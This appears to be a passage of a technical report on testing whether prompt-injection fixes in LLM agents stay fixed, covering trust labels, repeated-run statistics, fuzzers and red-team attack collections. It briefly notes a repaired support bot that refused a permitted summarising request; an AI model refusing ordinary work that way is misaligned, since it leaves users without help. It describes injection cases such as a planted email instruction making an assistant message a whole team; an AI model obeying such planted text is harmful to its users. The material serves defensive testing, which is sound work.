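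| A reminder set by the user | The reminder appears and is marked trusted | A fix labels everything untrusted or discards all events |

The test reads the program's own list of sources, so it automatically covers any source a programmer adds to that list. This works only if every new source has to be on the list. The function that accepts events should therefore reject any source that isn't listed, and a separate check can search the code for other places that write to the prompt. Without these measures, the list could become out of date, as OpenClaw's list of blocked settings did.

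The developers should then break the fix on purpose, and confirm that the test fails each time. They could remove the label for one source, or make events trusted by default. The test should also fail on the last vulnerable release. A comment beside it should name the advisory and state the rule, so that nobody changes the expected result for convenience. OpenClaw's Telegram test shows that a test can record the wrong rule, because it treated the flawed behaviour as correct until the developers reversed its expected result.

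### A harmless case beside each hostile one

The user's reminder in the table is a control, a case that should keep working. Without one, a fix that disables the feature would pass every security test.

Controls are harder to write when a model produces the answer. *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a tutorial by Giskard, which makes testing tools, uses a support bot for a fictional shop. A customer asks the bot to summarize feedback that contains a planted instruction to include a certain phrase. The test checks that the reply doesn't contain that phrase. It also requires the reply to be longer than 40 characters, as a rough sign that the bot summarized the feedback.

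The repaired bot passed both checks without summarising the feedback. It refused the request and listed the topics it could discuss, which took more than 40 characters. Giskard acknowledges the problem and suggests requiring the reply to name the sentiment in the feedback.

For the caterer's email, the test could require the summary to mention that lunch is at noon. In a second control, the user should directly ask the assistant to tell the team about the change. The assistant should send the message, because the user is entitled to give that instruction. Together with the hostile case, this control checks whether the assistant distinguishes between sources or has just stopped sending messages.

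### PraisonAI: detected but not blocked

A test can also check the wrong stage of a protection. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, had a defence that graded suspicious text by severity. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-60086* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions before 4.6.78 blocked only text graded "critical". That grade required matching at least three families of detectors at once, so text that matched one or two could be graded "high" and still reach the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-61439* (2026) describes such threats as "logged without blocking".

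A test of the detector alone would have passed, because the detector correctly graded the suspicious message "high". A better test replaces the model with a stand-in that saves whatever it receives, then sends the message through the whole input path. The test fails if the message reaches the stand-in. It doesn't need a live model, and it gives the same result every time if the detectors follow fixed rules.

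This fix especially needs a harmless control, because once the software blocks text graded "high", a match with a single family of detectors may be enough to stop a message. The caterer's request to tell the whole team could plausibly trigger such a match, and users who lose ordinary mail will want the threshold raised again.

The two CVE numbers appear to cover one fault, since both records describe the same blocking threshold and list the same fixed version, although their severity scores differ (6.9 and 8.7). One test of the outcome would therefore cover both. The CVE Program's exception for imperfect detection doesn't obviously apply to either, because the detector recognised the text but the software still let it through.

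### Exact tests and live tests

Exact tests of the assembly code and the action limits are fast enough to run on every code change. Chronicle's six cut-point tests, run with simulated models, took 3.6 milliseconds in total. When an exact test fails, developers have a good idea which code to inspect.

These tests depend on the developers' understanding of how the parts fit together, which can be wrong or outdated. If a fake model response contains a field that the real provider no longer sends, a test can pass while the product fails. Xiong and colleagues found that reaching code deep inside an agent takes fake responses, stored data and sequences of calls that all meet the real components' requirements. Recordings help because they start with data from an actual run, but they become outdated too.

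A live end-to-end test uses the current model with the real prompt and tools. Of the methods described here, only this one can show whether the model ignores an instruction in the caterer's email. It is slower and costs money, and its results vary, so the team must run it repeatedly and set a threshold for passing. Dai and colleagues found that open-source projects rarely turn the risks in their designs into end-to-end checks.

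According to AI Engineer, Chawla and Koul use exact tests for guards and tool code and assess the model's behaviour separately, possibly with another model as judge. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) adapts the "test pyramid" from conventional software engineering, in which a project has many small, fast tests and fewer tests of the whole system. The paper reports case studies but no numerical comparison with projects that test differently, so the benefit is still uncertain.

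The right mix of exact and live tests depends on where the fix is. Limits on actions need only exact tests, protections trained into the model need live tests, and a trust label needs both.

Running both tests also helps explain a failure. If the label test fails on a new release after passing on the previous one, it is probably a regression. If the label is present but the live test starts failing, the cause is more likely a new model, a change elsewhere in the prompt or chance. With only the live test, maintainers would see the same failure in both situations and have to work out the cause from the code history.

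### When to rerun tests, and which to keep

Live tests need triggers besides code changes. OWASP recommends testing again after changes to prompts, models, tools, memory, approval steps, integrations or the sources an agent searches. *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), adds changes to permissions and to the way several agents work together. It also notes that quarterly tests of code that changes weekly leave most of an application untested most of the time. AWS is promoting its own testing product there, but the point about test frequency applies to any tool.

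Zhou also includes major updates to the documents an agent searches. Zhou recommends periodically rerunning selected tests on the live system as well, to catch unannounced changes.

For these reruns, Zhou proposes a frozen regression suite, a compact set of important cases and past failures that stays the same across versions. The team compares each set of results with earlier ones, looking for broken rules rather than differences in wording. Keeping the inputs fixed makes regressions visible, because if the attack text changed along with the software, a new failure might only mean that the new text was more persuasive.

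A frozen test suite becomes less informative as attackers change their methods. In a small example from Giskard's tutorial, the developers hardened the support bot and then repeated the original scan, in which a model can write new attack text on every run. The bot's pass rate rose from 33% to 67%, but it still failed the prompt injection scenario. These percentages mean little because they come from one run with three scenarios. The same bot then passed the handwritten permanent test, so a team with only that test would have seen a perfect score.

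Zhou's solution is to keep searching for new failures and add selected ones to the permanent suite. The team should report results for the old and new cases separately. Otherwise, adding difficult cases will look like a decline in the product, and an improvement on the new cases could hide a failure on an old one.

The old cases need maintenance too. If developers rename the email tool, a scenario that forbids the old name will pass whatever the agent does. OWASP's list of allowed tools prevents this, because a call to the renamed tool fails until someone approves the new name. Developers may also delete a test that has become inconvenient. Reenact compares results with an earlier baseline and fails the build if a check has been deleted, so a reviewer has to decide whether the project still needs that check.

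## Judging a fix when the model's answers vary: AgentAssay and repeated runs

A replay like Chronicle's takes the model out of the test, so only live runs can show whether the current model resists the instruction in the caterer's email. Because the model's answers vary, a team has to decide how many times to run the test and how many failures are enough to reject the fix.

### Why the same test gives different results

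A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, a process called sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can lead to a different tool call, after which the agent reads different material and the runs differ even more. One run of the email assistant might produce a summary and another a message to the team.

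Developers can control sampling by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero. A fixed seed repeats the same random choices if everything else stays the same. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of choosing at random.

Answers can still vary at temperature zero because providers process several customers' requests together in a batch. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the batch size affects this order and depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' requests can change an answer.

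These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 decisions (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were very close. But a long answer involves many decisions, and each affects the ones after it. In another of their tests, on maths problems, switching between the two batch sizes changed at least part of 53.8% of answers.

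A team that runs its own model can remove this source of variation. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used a more precise number format, no token changed, but the format takes about twice the memory and computation. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has a mode that makes results independent of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for this mode. Customers of a hosted model usually have neither option.

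A test can also look repeatable by accident. With 512-token inputs, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences at any of three batch sizes. With 384-token inputs, the differences disappeared at a batch size of 32 but remained at 8 and 16. If a team checks repeatability with only one email, the result may not hold for a slightly shorter one.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) also mentions silent model updates. Pinning the model to one exact version prevents them as long as the provider doesn't change that version, but the hardware can still vary. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the number and type of processors changed reasoning models' answers and accuracy, even without random sampling.

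Finally, an agent may read a web page or database that has changed since the last run. None of the three settings helps with that, so the test has to supply saved tool results.

| Source of variation | Fixed seed | Zero temperature | Pinned model | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Removes it if all else is equal | Removes it | No effect | None needed |
| Batching | No effect | No effect | No effect | A batch-independent mode on the team's own servers |
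| Silent model updates | No effect | No effect | Removes them if the provider keeps the version unchanged | Running a saved copy of the model |
| Changing tool results | No effect | No effect | No effect | Saved or simulated results |

Removing all variation can hide a failure. If customers use the assistant at an ordinary temperature, a test at temperature zero examines only the most likely answer, which may be a harmless summary even if one in 20 sampled answers would message the team. A fixed seed has a similar drawback, since 100 identical runs amount to one observation. Fixed settings are useful for reproducing a failure, but testers who want to know how often customers will see it should use the customers' settings.

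### What a series of clean runs can show

If the assistant fails in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are seen, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

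| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 5% flaw | Chance of missing a 1% flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Below 0.001% | 4.9% |

So 20 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. They would show that a flaw no longer occurs in nearly every run, but the fix may only have made it rarer.

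Low attack success rates matter because an attacker can often try again. If an attack succeeds in 2% of independent tries, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A true rate of 1% remains possible even after 300 clean runs, and at that rate the chance over 50 tries is about 39%. The same arithmetic applies to the attack success rates that model developers publish.

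### When the runs are not independent

These formulas fail if one run's result makes another's more likely. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a provider that saves its answer to a request and returns it when the same request comes again. Twenty runs could then contain one answer copied 20 times. A provider might also update the model halfway through, so that the results come from two models. If an agent keeps memories between runs, a refusal in the first run may influence the rest.

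Bhardwaj's remedies include changing the seed and temperature between runs, randomising their order and finishing the test quickly. But if the temperature changes, the measured rate averages over settings that customers may never use. Starting each run with a new seed and an empty memory seems safer.

Repeating one email also reveals little about other emails. A team might run 30 wordings ten times each. If some wordings nearly always work and others never do, the 300 runs provide only slightly more information about new wordings than running each wording once would. The team should report the results by wording and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between wordings.

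The 64% figure also assumes that the tries are independent. Suppose the average is 2% because the attack always works on one installation in 50, which has an unusual setting, and never works on the others. Fifty tries against a randomly chosen installation would then have a 2% chance of succeeding, the same as one try. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

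### Two failures against eight

Suppose the old release of the assistant fails in 2 of 100 runs and the new one in 8 of 100. Ten failures in total are not much evidence that a change undid the fix, although the fourfold rise in the observed failure rate might lead a maintainer to start looking for one.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two counts, starts by assuming the releases are equally safe. If chance alone distributed the ten failures over the 200 runs, the old release would get two or fewer about 5.03% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction raises the probability to about 10%.

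The 95% range is about 0.2% to 7% for the old release's rate and 3.5% to 15% for the new one's, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger than six percentage points. The team needs more runs and can't yet conclude that the releases are equally safe. By Bhardwaj's formula, it would need about 220 runs of each release to have a 90% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 8%.

Large changes can be detected with far fewer runs. Commey added a set of general rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5, which was answering questions from supplied documents. The number of cases that met the requirements for citations and content fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The result shows why a team should rerun its tests even after an edit meant to improve the prompt, although the experiment didn't test security.

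### False alarms across many tests and releases

A project with 50 live tests makes 50 comparisons for every release. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The team should expect two or three false alarms even if the new release is no worse. A split of two failures against eight is therefore even weaker evidence if somebody noticed it because it was the worst of 50 results.

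AgentAssay uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm in the suite to 5%. The software sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had become worse. With 50 tests, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/50, or 0.001, to count as a regression. If it meets that limit, the limit for the next is 0.05/49, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. Because these limits are stricter, detecting a real regression takes more runs.

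The correction covers one release at a time, so false alarms still accumulate in a project that releases as often as OpenClaw. If each release has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over ten releases is about 40%.

A reasonable response to an alarm is to collect a new set of runs, of a size fixed in advance, and judge the release on those. Retrying until the test passes is dangerous. If a flaw appears in 5% of runs, a 20-run test misses it 36% of the time. If the team also accepts the release when a second set of 20 is clean, the flaw gets through 59% of the time.

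These false alarms are mistaken claims that a rate has risen. If the assistant sent an unauthorised message, that is a failure whatever the p-value. The statistics only help us decide whether the new release made such failures more common.

### AgentAssay's definition of a regression

AgentAssay is an open-source Python library that applies these methods to agents. Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, defines an agent as a combination of prompt, tools, model and control code, so a change to any of them can cause a regression. The developer supplies an input and a rule for judging the output. AgentAssay runs the agent repeatedly and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

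In the simplest test, the developer sets a minimum pass rate. AgentAssay calculates a 95% range for the true rate and returns a pass only if the whole range is at or above the minimum. If the whole range is below the minimum, the agent fails. Any other result is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example, the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, which is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but a pass after 200.

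For a prompt injection test, an 85% minimum would be very low. A team that wanted at least 99% of runs to be safe would get a pass only after 381 runs without a failure. This is more than the 300 in the earlier table because AgentAssay uses a two-sided range, which is more cautious.

AgentAssay reports a regression between releases only when the new release's pass rate is significantly lower, for instance by Fisher's exact test, and the drop is at least as large as a minimum the developer has chosen. The minimum prevents a very large test from blocking a release over a trivial difference. AgentAssay returns a pass if the difference isn't significant and there were enough runs to detect a drop of the chosen size. All other results are inconclusive.

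Bhardwaj's examples use a minimum drop of ten percentage points. At that setting, a rise in unsafe runs from 2% to 8% would not count as a regression, no matter how many runs the team did. Once the difference became statistically significant, the verdict would be inconclusive. A security team would need a much smaller minimum and more runs.

AgentAssay can also control releases. A fail blocks the release, and an inconclusive result sends it to a person for review. A release that passes can go out automatically if the tests also exercised enough of the agent's tools and paths. Bhardwaj prefers to judge outputs with fixed rules rather than a second model, because the second model's mistakes would affect the measured pass rate. The earlier check of whether the assistant called the sending tool is one such rule.

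### How AgentAssay saves runs

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent can cost $5 to $15 per run. Fifty tests with 100 runs each would then cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every release.

The most established way to reduce the number of runs is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The developer chooses an acceptable pass rate and one that would be too low. After each run, the software calculates which rate fits the results better, and it stops when the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's example, the rates are 90% and 80%, and a fixed-size test would take about 109 runs. The sequential test takes about 52 on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed.

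AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a fingerprint of 14 numbers, covering features such as the tools used, the number of steps, the length of the output and the cost. It then compares the average fingerprints of two versions, which can reveal a change in the agent's behaviour before its pass rate changes. But the change may be an improvement, such as when a fix stops the assistant from calling the sending tool. The comparison could also miss a rare unauthorised message, which might barely affect the average. For security, a changed fingerprint is better treated as a reason to run more tests than as enough to decide whether a fix works.

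Other methods depend on assumptions that may not hold in a security test. One replaces some runs with runs on a cheaper model that behaves similarly, but similar behaviour on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee similar resistance to injection. Another starts the sequential test with results from an earlier version. This assumes that the versions have similar pass rates, which is what a regression test is supposed to check. AgentAssay can also reuse recorded runs for some checks, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that evaluating a new release against an earlier one still requires new runs of the new release.

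### What Bhardwaj's experiments measured

Bhardwaj made 7,605 runs with five models at a total cost of $227. The agents' three tasks were online shopping, customer support and writing code. In the first phase, each combination of model and task had 50 runs in each of seven configurations, or 5,250 runs in all. The amount of text varied widely, even for one model. Mistral-Large-3 averaged 561 tokens per run, with a standard deviation of 346.

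The second phase compared five ways of testing, using four of the models and 25 repetitions for each combination. The table shows the main results, where "detection" is the share of comparisons in which the method reported a change in behaviour.

| Method | Average new runs | Average cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
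| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with the number of runs adjusted to the agent's variability | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| Full system, including recorded runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the first two methods had no regression to find, and their zeros don't show that pass/fail tests are useless. The 86% also doesn't measure how often fingerprints catch a worse release, and Bhardwaj had not yet completed experiments with deliberately introduced regressions. The paper's detection figures are inconsistent too, with 86% and 94% in its table but 79%, 80% and 98% in parts of the text.

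The 78% saving from sequential testing has the same limitation. Without failures, the test stops at the same point every time, here after 22 runs. That many clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 13%. To distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one with the same error limits, the sequential test would need 55 clean runs to return a pass. None of the experiments involved attacks, so AgentAssay's value for prompt injection tests is unproven. Its three verdicts use well-established statistics and are useful without the rest of the system.

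### CASPER: choosing which groups to test first

Sequential testing reduces the number of runs each test needs. CASPER, a method from the University of Ottawa and Huawei Canada, helps a team with a large suite decide which tests to run first after a change. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue that one failed test reveals too little about a system with a language model, while an overall score hides which behaviour has changed. They therefore work with groups of similar tests, called slices.

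CASPER builds the slices from the old version's logs and results. It takes ten measurements of each run, such as the share of steps spent checking the work, and looks for groups of runs with similar measurements in which nearly all tests passed or nearly all failed. After a change, it runs one to four tests from each slice on the new version. It uses the results to predict which slices have become worse and ranks those first for further testing.

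The researchers examined two model changes and two prompt changes by running a simple coding agent on 500 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
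| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes improved the overall score, yet each made some slices worse. After the second prompt change, the agent solved far more problems but did worse on a fifth of the slices.

CASPER ranked the worse slices higher than a random order did in every comparison, by 7.7% to 49.5% on a measure of how early they appeared in the list. The gain was smallest with one test per slice after the change to another model family. With four tests per slice, the gains were 37% to 46%, but the team would already have run 208 of the 500 tests, or 240 for the suite with 60 slices.

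Some of the "worse" slices may reflect chance. Muse and colleagues counted any rise in failures as a regression, so one changed result could make even a slice of five tests "worse". They set the temperature to zero, but batching can still make the model's answers vary.

CASPER's evaluation did not cover security, where the method would need care. Tests for a wake hook and a scheduled job might produce similar logs but depend on different trust labels, so a sample from the slice could miss the label that had disappeared. CASPER seems better suited to choosing among hundreds of attack wordings or ordinary tasks. A project should still run every test for a flaw it has already fixed.

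### Whether a security test should tolerate any failures

The first reason for zero tolerance is that attackers can try again. A 2% failure rate may be acceptable for badly worded summaries, but an outsider who can send 50 emails may need only one to succeed. The damage can also be permanent, since nobody can take back a leaked password. Finally, one confirmed failure proves that the flaw is still reachable, no matter how many other runs pass.

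A tolerated rate can also creep upwards. If each release may be one percentage point worse than the last, the rate could rise from 1% to 5% in four releases without any test failing. Comparing every release with a fixed limit, as well as with the previous release, prevents this.

The case for stating a tolerated failure rate is that no number of runs can prove a rate of zero. AgentAssay doesn't accept a minimum pass rate of 100%, and its range could never establish one. A rule of "no failures" therefore allows some failure rate without stating it, and that rate depends on the number of runs. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass a 20-run test 82% of the time but a 300-run test only 5% of the time. Under such a rule, a team can improve its chances of release by testing less. A rule that allows one failure in 500 runs is much stricter than one that allows none in 20, although it sounds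 more lenient. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1% for the first rule and 14% for the second.

Zero tolerance may also be unworkable when the test depends on the model alone. If a thorough test fails for every release, developers may start to ignore it or run it fewer times. Commey treats numerical thresholds as starting points that teams adjust to their own risks. He suggests at least 100 examples for an early product, with larger samples and narrower ranges where the risk is higher.

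The release rule should depend on whether ordinary software or the model itself provides the protection. If software is supposed to block an unapproved message or attach a trust label, one failure should stop the release. If the protection is the model's own resistance, it is more honest to state a limit on the failure rate, provided the team also states the number of runs and the upper bound on that rate. Someone should still examine each failure, since a single run may reveal a missing check.

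For the email assistant, the team could allow the model to request the forbidden message in at most one of 500 runs and require the software to block that request every time. If the software has no such check, the team has to decide whether the 1% upper bound is acceptable, given what the message could contain and how often a stranger could try to trigger it.

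## Fuzzing tools and integrations: ToolFuzz, ChainFuzzer and the problem of duplicates

Running the caterer's email more times gives a better estimate of how often that email misleads the assistant, but it doesn't test calendar invitations. Any list of old attacks has this limit, because each test sends known text along a known route. For example, OpenClaw's tests for the flaws fixed in 2026.4.8 couldn't be expected to catch the missing label on scheduled jobs. A list can also miss a new form of an old flaw, such as a reworded version of a message that a filter blocks.

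Fuzzing automatically generates many unusual inputs to find ones that break a program. It can try combinations that no developer thought of, but only within the kinds of input that the fuzzer's designers included.

### How a fuzzer searches

A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *VeriGrey*. It changes one of them, runs the software on the result and applies an oracle to decide whether the run failed. It saves the failures for developers to examine. It also keeps inputs that made the software do something new without failing, and changes those in later rounds.

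Conventional fuzzers usually look for inputs that trigger new paths through the code. This works less well for agents, because the code around the model can run the same way whether the model chooses to read a file or overwrite it. VeriGrey, a fuzzer for agents, records which tools the agent calls and in what order, and keeps an input if it produces a new sequence. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, VeriGrey outperformed a method without access to this record by 33%.

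Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on OpenClaw, starting with ten malicious skills (add-ons for the agent). VeriGrey found working variants of all ten with one model and of nine with another. A regression suite built from the original ten would have contained none of these variants.

Still, the sequence of tools does not reveal every prompt-handling flaw. If the email assistant reads an unlabelled calendar invitation and then writes a normal summary, the sequence is the same as for a labelled one. Nothing would lead the fuzzer to keep that input unless its oracle also checked the assembled prompt.

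### ToolFuzz: mistakes with no attacker

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests for errors in tool documentation, the instructions a model is given for using each tool. It varies the user's request to find cases where the tool stops with an error or the agent gives a wrong answer.

The first kind is easy to recognise. For the second, ToolFuzz writes several requests with the same meaning, such as one with "San Francisco" and another with "SF". It checks whether the agent gives the tool the same input each time and whether the outputs match. A language model also answers the requests, and ToolFuzz compares the model's most common answer with the agent's. It reports a failure only if all three checks fail.

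The researchers tested 32 public tools from LangChain, a library for building agents, and 35 they had made themselves. When they searched the LangChain tools for wrong answers, ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 requests. They checked these by hand and found 622 real failures and 534 false alarms (46%). Two simpler methods, which asked a model to invent test requests, found 11 and 15 real failures, and more than 90% of their reports were false alarms.

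In one real failure, a user asked for cancer papers from 2020 and the agent returned one from 2024. The search tool's documentation didn't explain how to specify a date. This was an ordinary error, since nobody was trying to mislead the agent.

An agent's run can look successful even when it exposes a security flaw. If the caterer's email causes the assistant to message the whole team, every tool may work correctly and no error appears. *LogicHunter* (2026), a paper on testing agent frameworks, describes a similar problem with ordinary bugs, some of which cause the wrong behavior without interrupting the run. For prompt injection, the oracle must also check who was entitled to request the action. ToolFuzz doesn't check this, so a clean result from it is not evidence that an injection fix still works.

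### ChainFuzzer: flaws that need several tools

ChainFuzzer looks for security flaws, particularly those that arise when an agent combines tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's file run as a program on the user's machine.

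ChainFuzzer first analyses the code to find tools that can do something dangerous with their input, such as run a command. It then works backwards to find other tools whose output could reach them, directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discards tool sequences that serve no plausible task. For each remaining sequence, ChainFuzzer writes a user request and revises it until the agent follows the sequence five times in a row. Finally, it introduces test input through the user's request or outside content, varies it and checks whether it has an unsafe effect at the dangerous tool.

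The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw, with 998 tools between them. They confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents, and 302 of these (83%) needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed them.

Only 140 of the flaws involved outside content, as in the advisories discussed earlier. The other 225 required a malicious user. That is a serious risk for an agent that a company hosts for strangers, but a much smaller one for an assistant that only its owner can instruct.

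The results also don't show how often customers would encounter these flaws. ChainFuzzer's first drafts of the user requests led the agent through the intended sequence in 27% of runs, compared with 95% after revision. Ordinary requests may lead the agent through it less often than the revised ones do. By the formula used earlier for clean runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 55% even after five successes in a row.

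### Testing a rule instead of an example

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every valid input. The developer writes the rule and a generator that produces inputs, and a library runs the test on many of them. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, illustrate this with a function that sorts a list. One rule is that the output must be in order, but a function that loses some of the numbers would still pass, so the test also needs a rule that nothing is missing.

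Trust labels need two similar rules: all outside text has a label, and none of the text is missing. A generator that varied the wording, length and order of events could turn the earlier label test, which uses one harmless event from each source, into a property-based test. Running thousands of cases would take little compute.

*AgenTest* (2026) comes closer to property-based testing of a whole agent. It extracts business rules from an agent's materials and from knowledge of the field. For each rule, it sets up a situation, talks to the agent and looks for a violation. On three parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, it found violations of 89 distinct rules with one model and 121 with another. The failures included missing authorisation and confirmation, which also matter for prompt injection.

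"Agentic property-based testing" usually means that an agent writes property-based tests for other software, although Huo and colleagues list it among methods adapted to agents. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) applied it to 100 Python packages, including NumPy, and their agent produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% valid, which implies a cost of about $9.93 per valid bug. The agent could not always tell a bug from a deliberate choice. A project that used this method on its context assembly code would have the same problem unless its documentation stated which sources are trusted.

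### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Automated searches can produce thousands of successful attacks that are nearly the same. Zorz reported on this problem for Help Net Security in November 2026, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The article covers *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

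The researchers used two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 tasks. They collected the attacks that worked and trained the target model to resist them. They then tested the model on 40 other tasks with three kinds of attack it had not been trained on. The table shows the worst of the three results. "Reinforcement" training rewards the model for good outcomes, while "supervised" training has it imitate correct examples.

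| Model and training | RL-Hammer attacks collected | Tasks hijacked afterwards | PISmith attacks collected | Tasks hijacked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 | 6 of 40 | 7,132 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 1,783 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 1,671 | 6 of 40 | 1,783 | 8 of 40 |

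In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller. But two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Even for 11 against 19, Fisher's exact test gives about a 10% probability that a gap at least that large would occur by chance. The test is only a rough check here because both models faced the same tasks. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

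He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Each attack tool is rewarded for successful attacks, so it tends to reuse a technique that works. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such rewordings may learn to resist one technique while remaining vulnerable to others.

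To identify repeats, the researchers compared techniques instead of wording. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software then reduced these descriptions to up to 32 recurring techniques. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how well those techniques explained attacks from a separate collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds.

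The researchers don't report how many of the 7,132 attacks were repeats, so the "thousands of times" in the article's headline is not a measured count. They also hadn't compared the scoring model's judgments with people's. They don't claim that repetition alone weakened the defence.

A large collection isn't harmful in itself. PIPETTE's own attack tool, which earns an extra reward for new techniques, collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. After training on these attacks, the model had its lowest worst-case counts of hijacked tasks, eight with reinforcement training and one with supervised training.

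### Counting causes instead of attacks

ToolFuzz's results show the same problem for ordinary errors, and this time the researchers counted the distinct ones. The table compares three ways of finding requests that make a tool stop with an error.

| Method | Requests tried | Requests that caused an error | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with the tool's documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
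| A model with the documentation and source code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |

The first method produced 11 times as many failing requests as ToolFuzz but fewer distinct errors, so a team that counted only failures would have chosen the wrong method.

Whether two flaws count as distinct depends on the purpose. ChainFuzzer's 365 flaws end at no more than 199 dangerous tools, so many of them must share a tool. Restricting the input to one of those tools might fix several flaws at once. Naziri and colleagues counted a bug as a "duplicate" if somebody else had already reported it, which applied to 44 of their 180 reports on databases, compilers and other software. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136.

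For regression testing, it is most useful to group findings by the repair that would close them. Grouping by symptom can remove tests that are still needed. For example, OpenClaw's wake hook and scheduled job flaws both mislabelled events. If a team merged them for that reason and kept only the wake hook test, it would lose the test for the scheduled job flaw.

Repeated attacks still help estimate how often one technique succeeds, but their number is a poor measure of coverage. If a team tests the email assistant with 7,000 attacks, all in the body of an email, it hasn't tested attachments or calendar invitations. A list of the sources of text, techniques and forbidden actions tested, with the number of runs for each, would be more informative. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted standard for judging whether an agent's tests are sufficient, so each project has to choose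 its own list.

### What code analysis found in OpenClaw

Automated code analysis can find parallel paths without generating attacks. Fort reports that a system built by AISLE, a security company, found 15 (21%) of the 73 OpenClaw vulnerabilities public at the time. One was critical, nine were high-severity and five moderate.

Most of them concerned whether a caller was allowed to use the agent. The voice-call, Twitch and Nextcloud Talk integrations each had their own code for checking this, and an outsider could get each check to return the wrong result. This fits the Texas A&M researchers' explanation that OpenClaw made trust decisions separately in many places. A fuzzer that sends messages only through Slack will never test the Twitch integration, whereas a code analyser can examine both.

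In one of the flaws, an outsider could bypass the access check when OpenClaw failed to look up a channel's type. A fuzzer that looked only for failed lookups would have recorded an ordinary error and missed the bypass.

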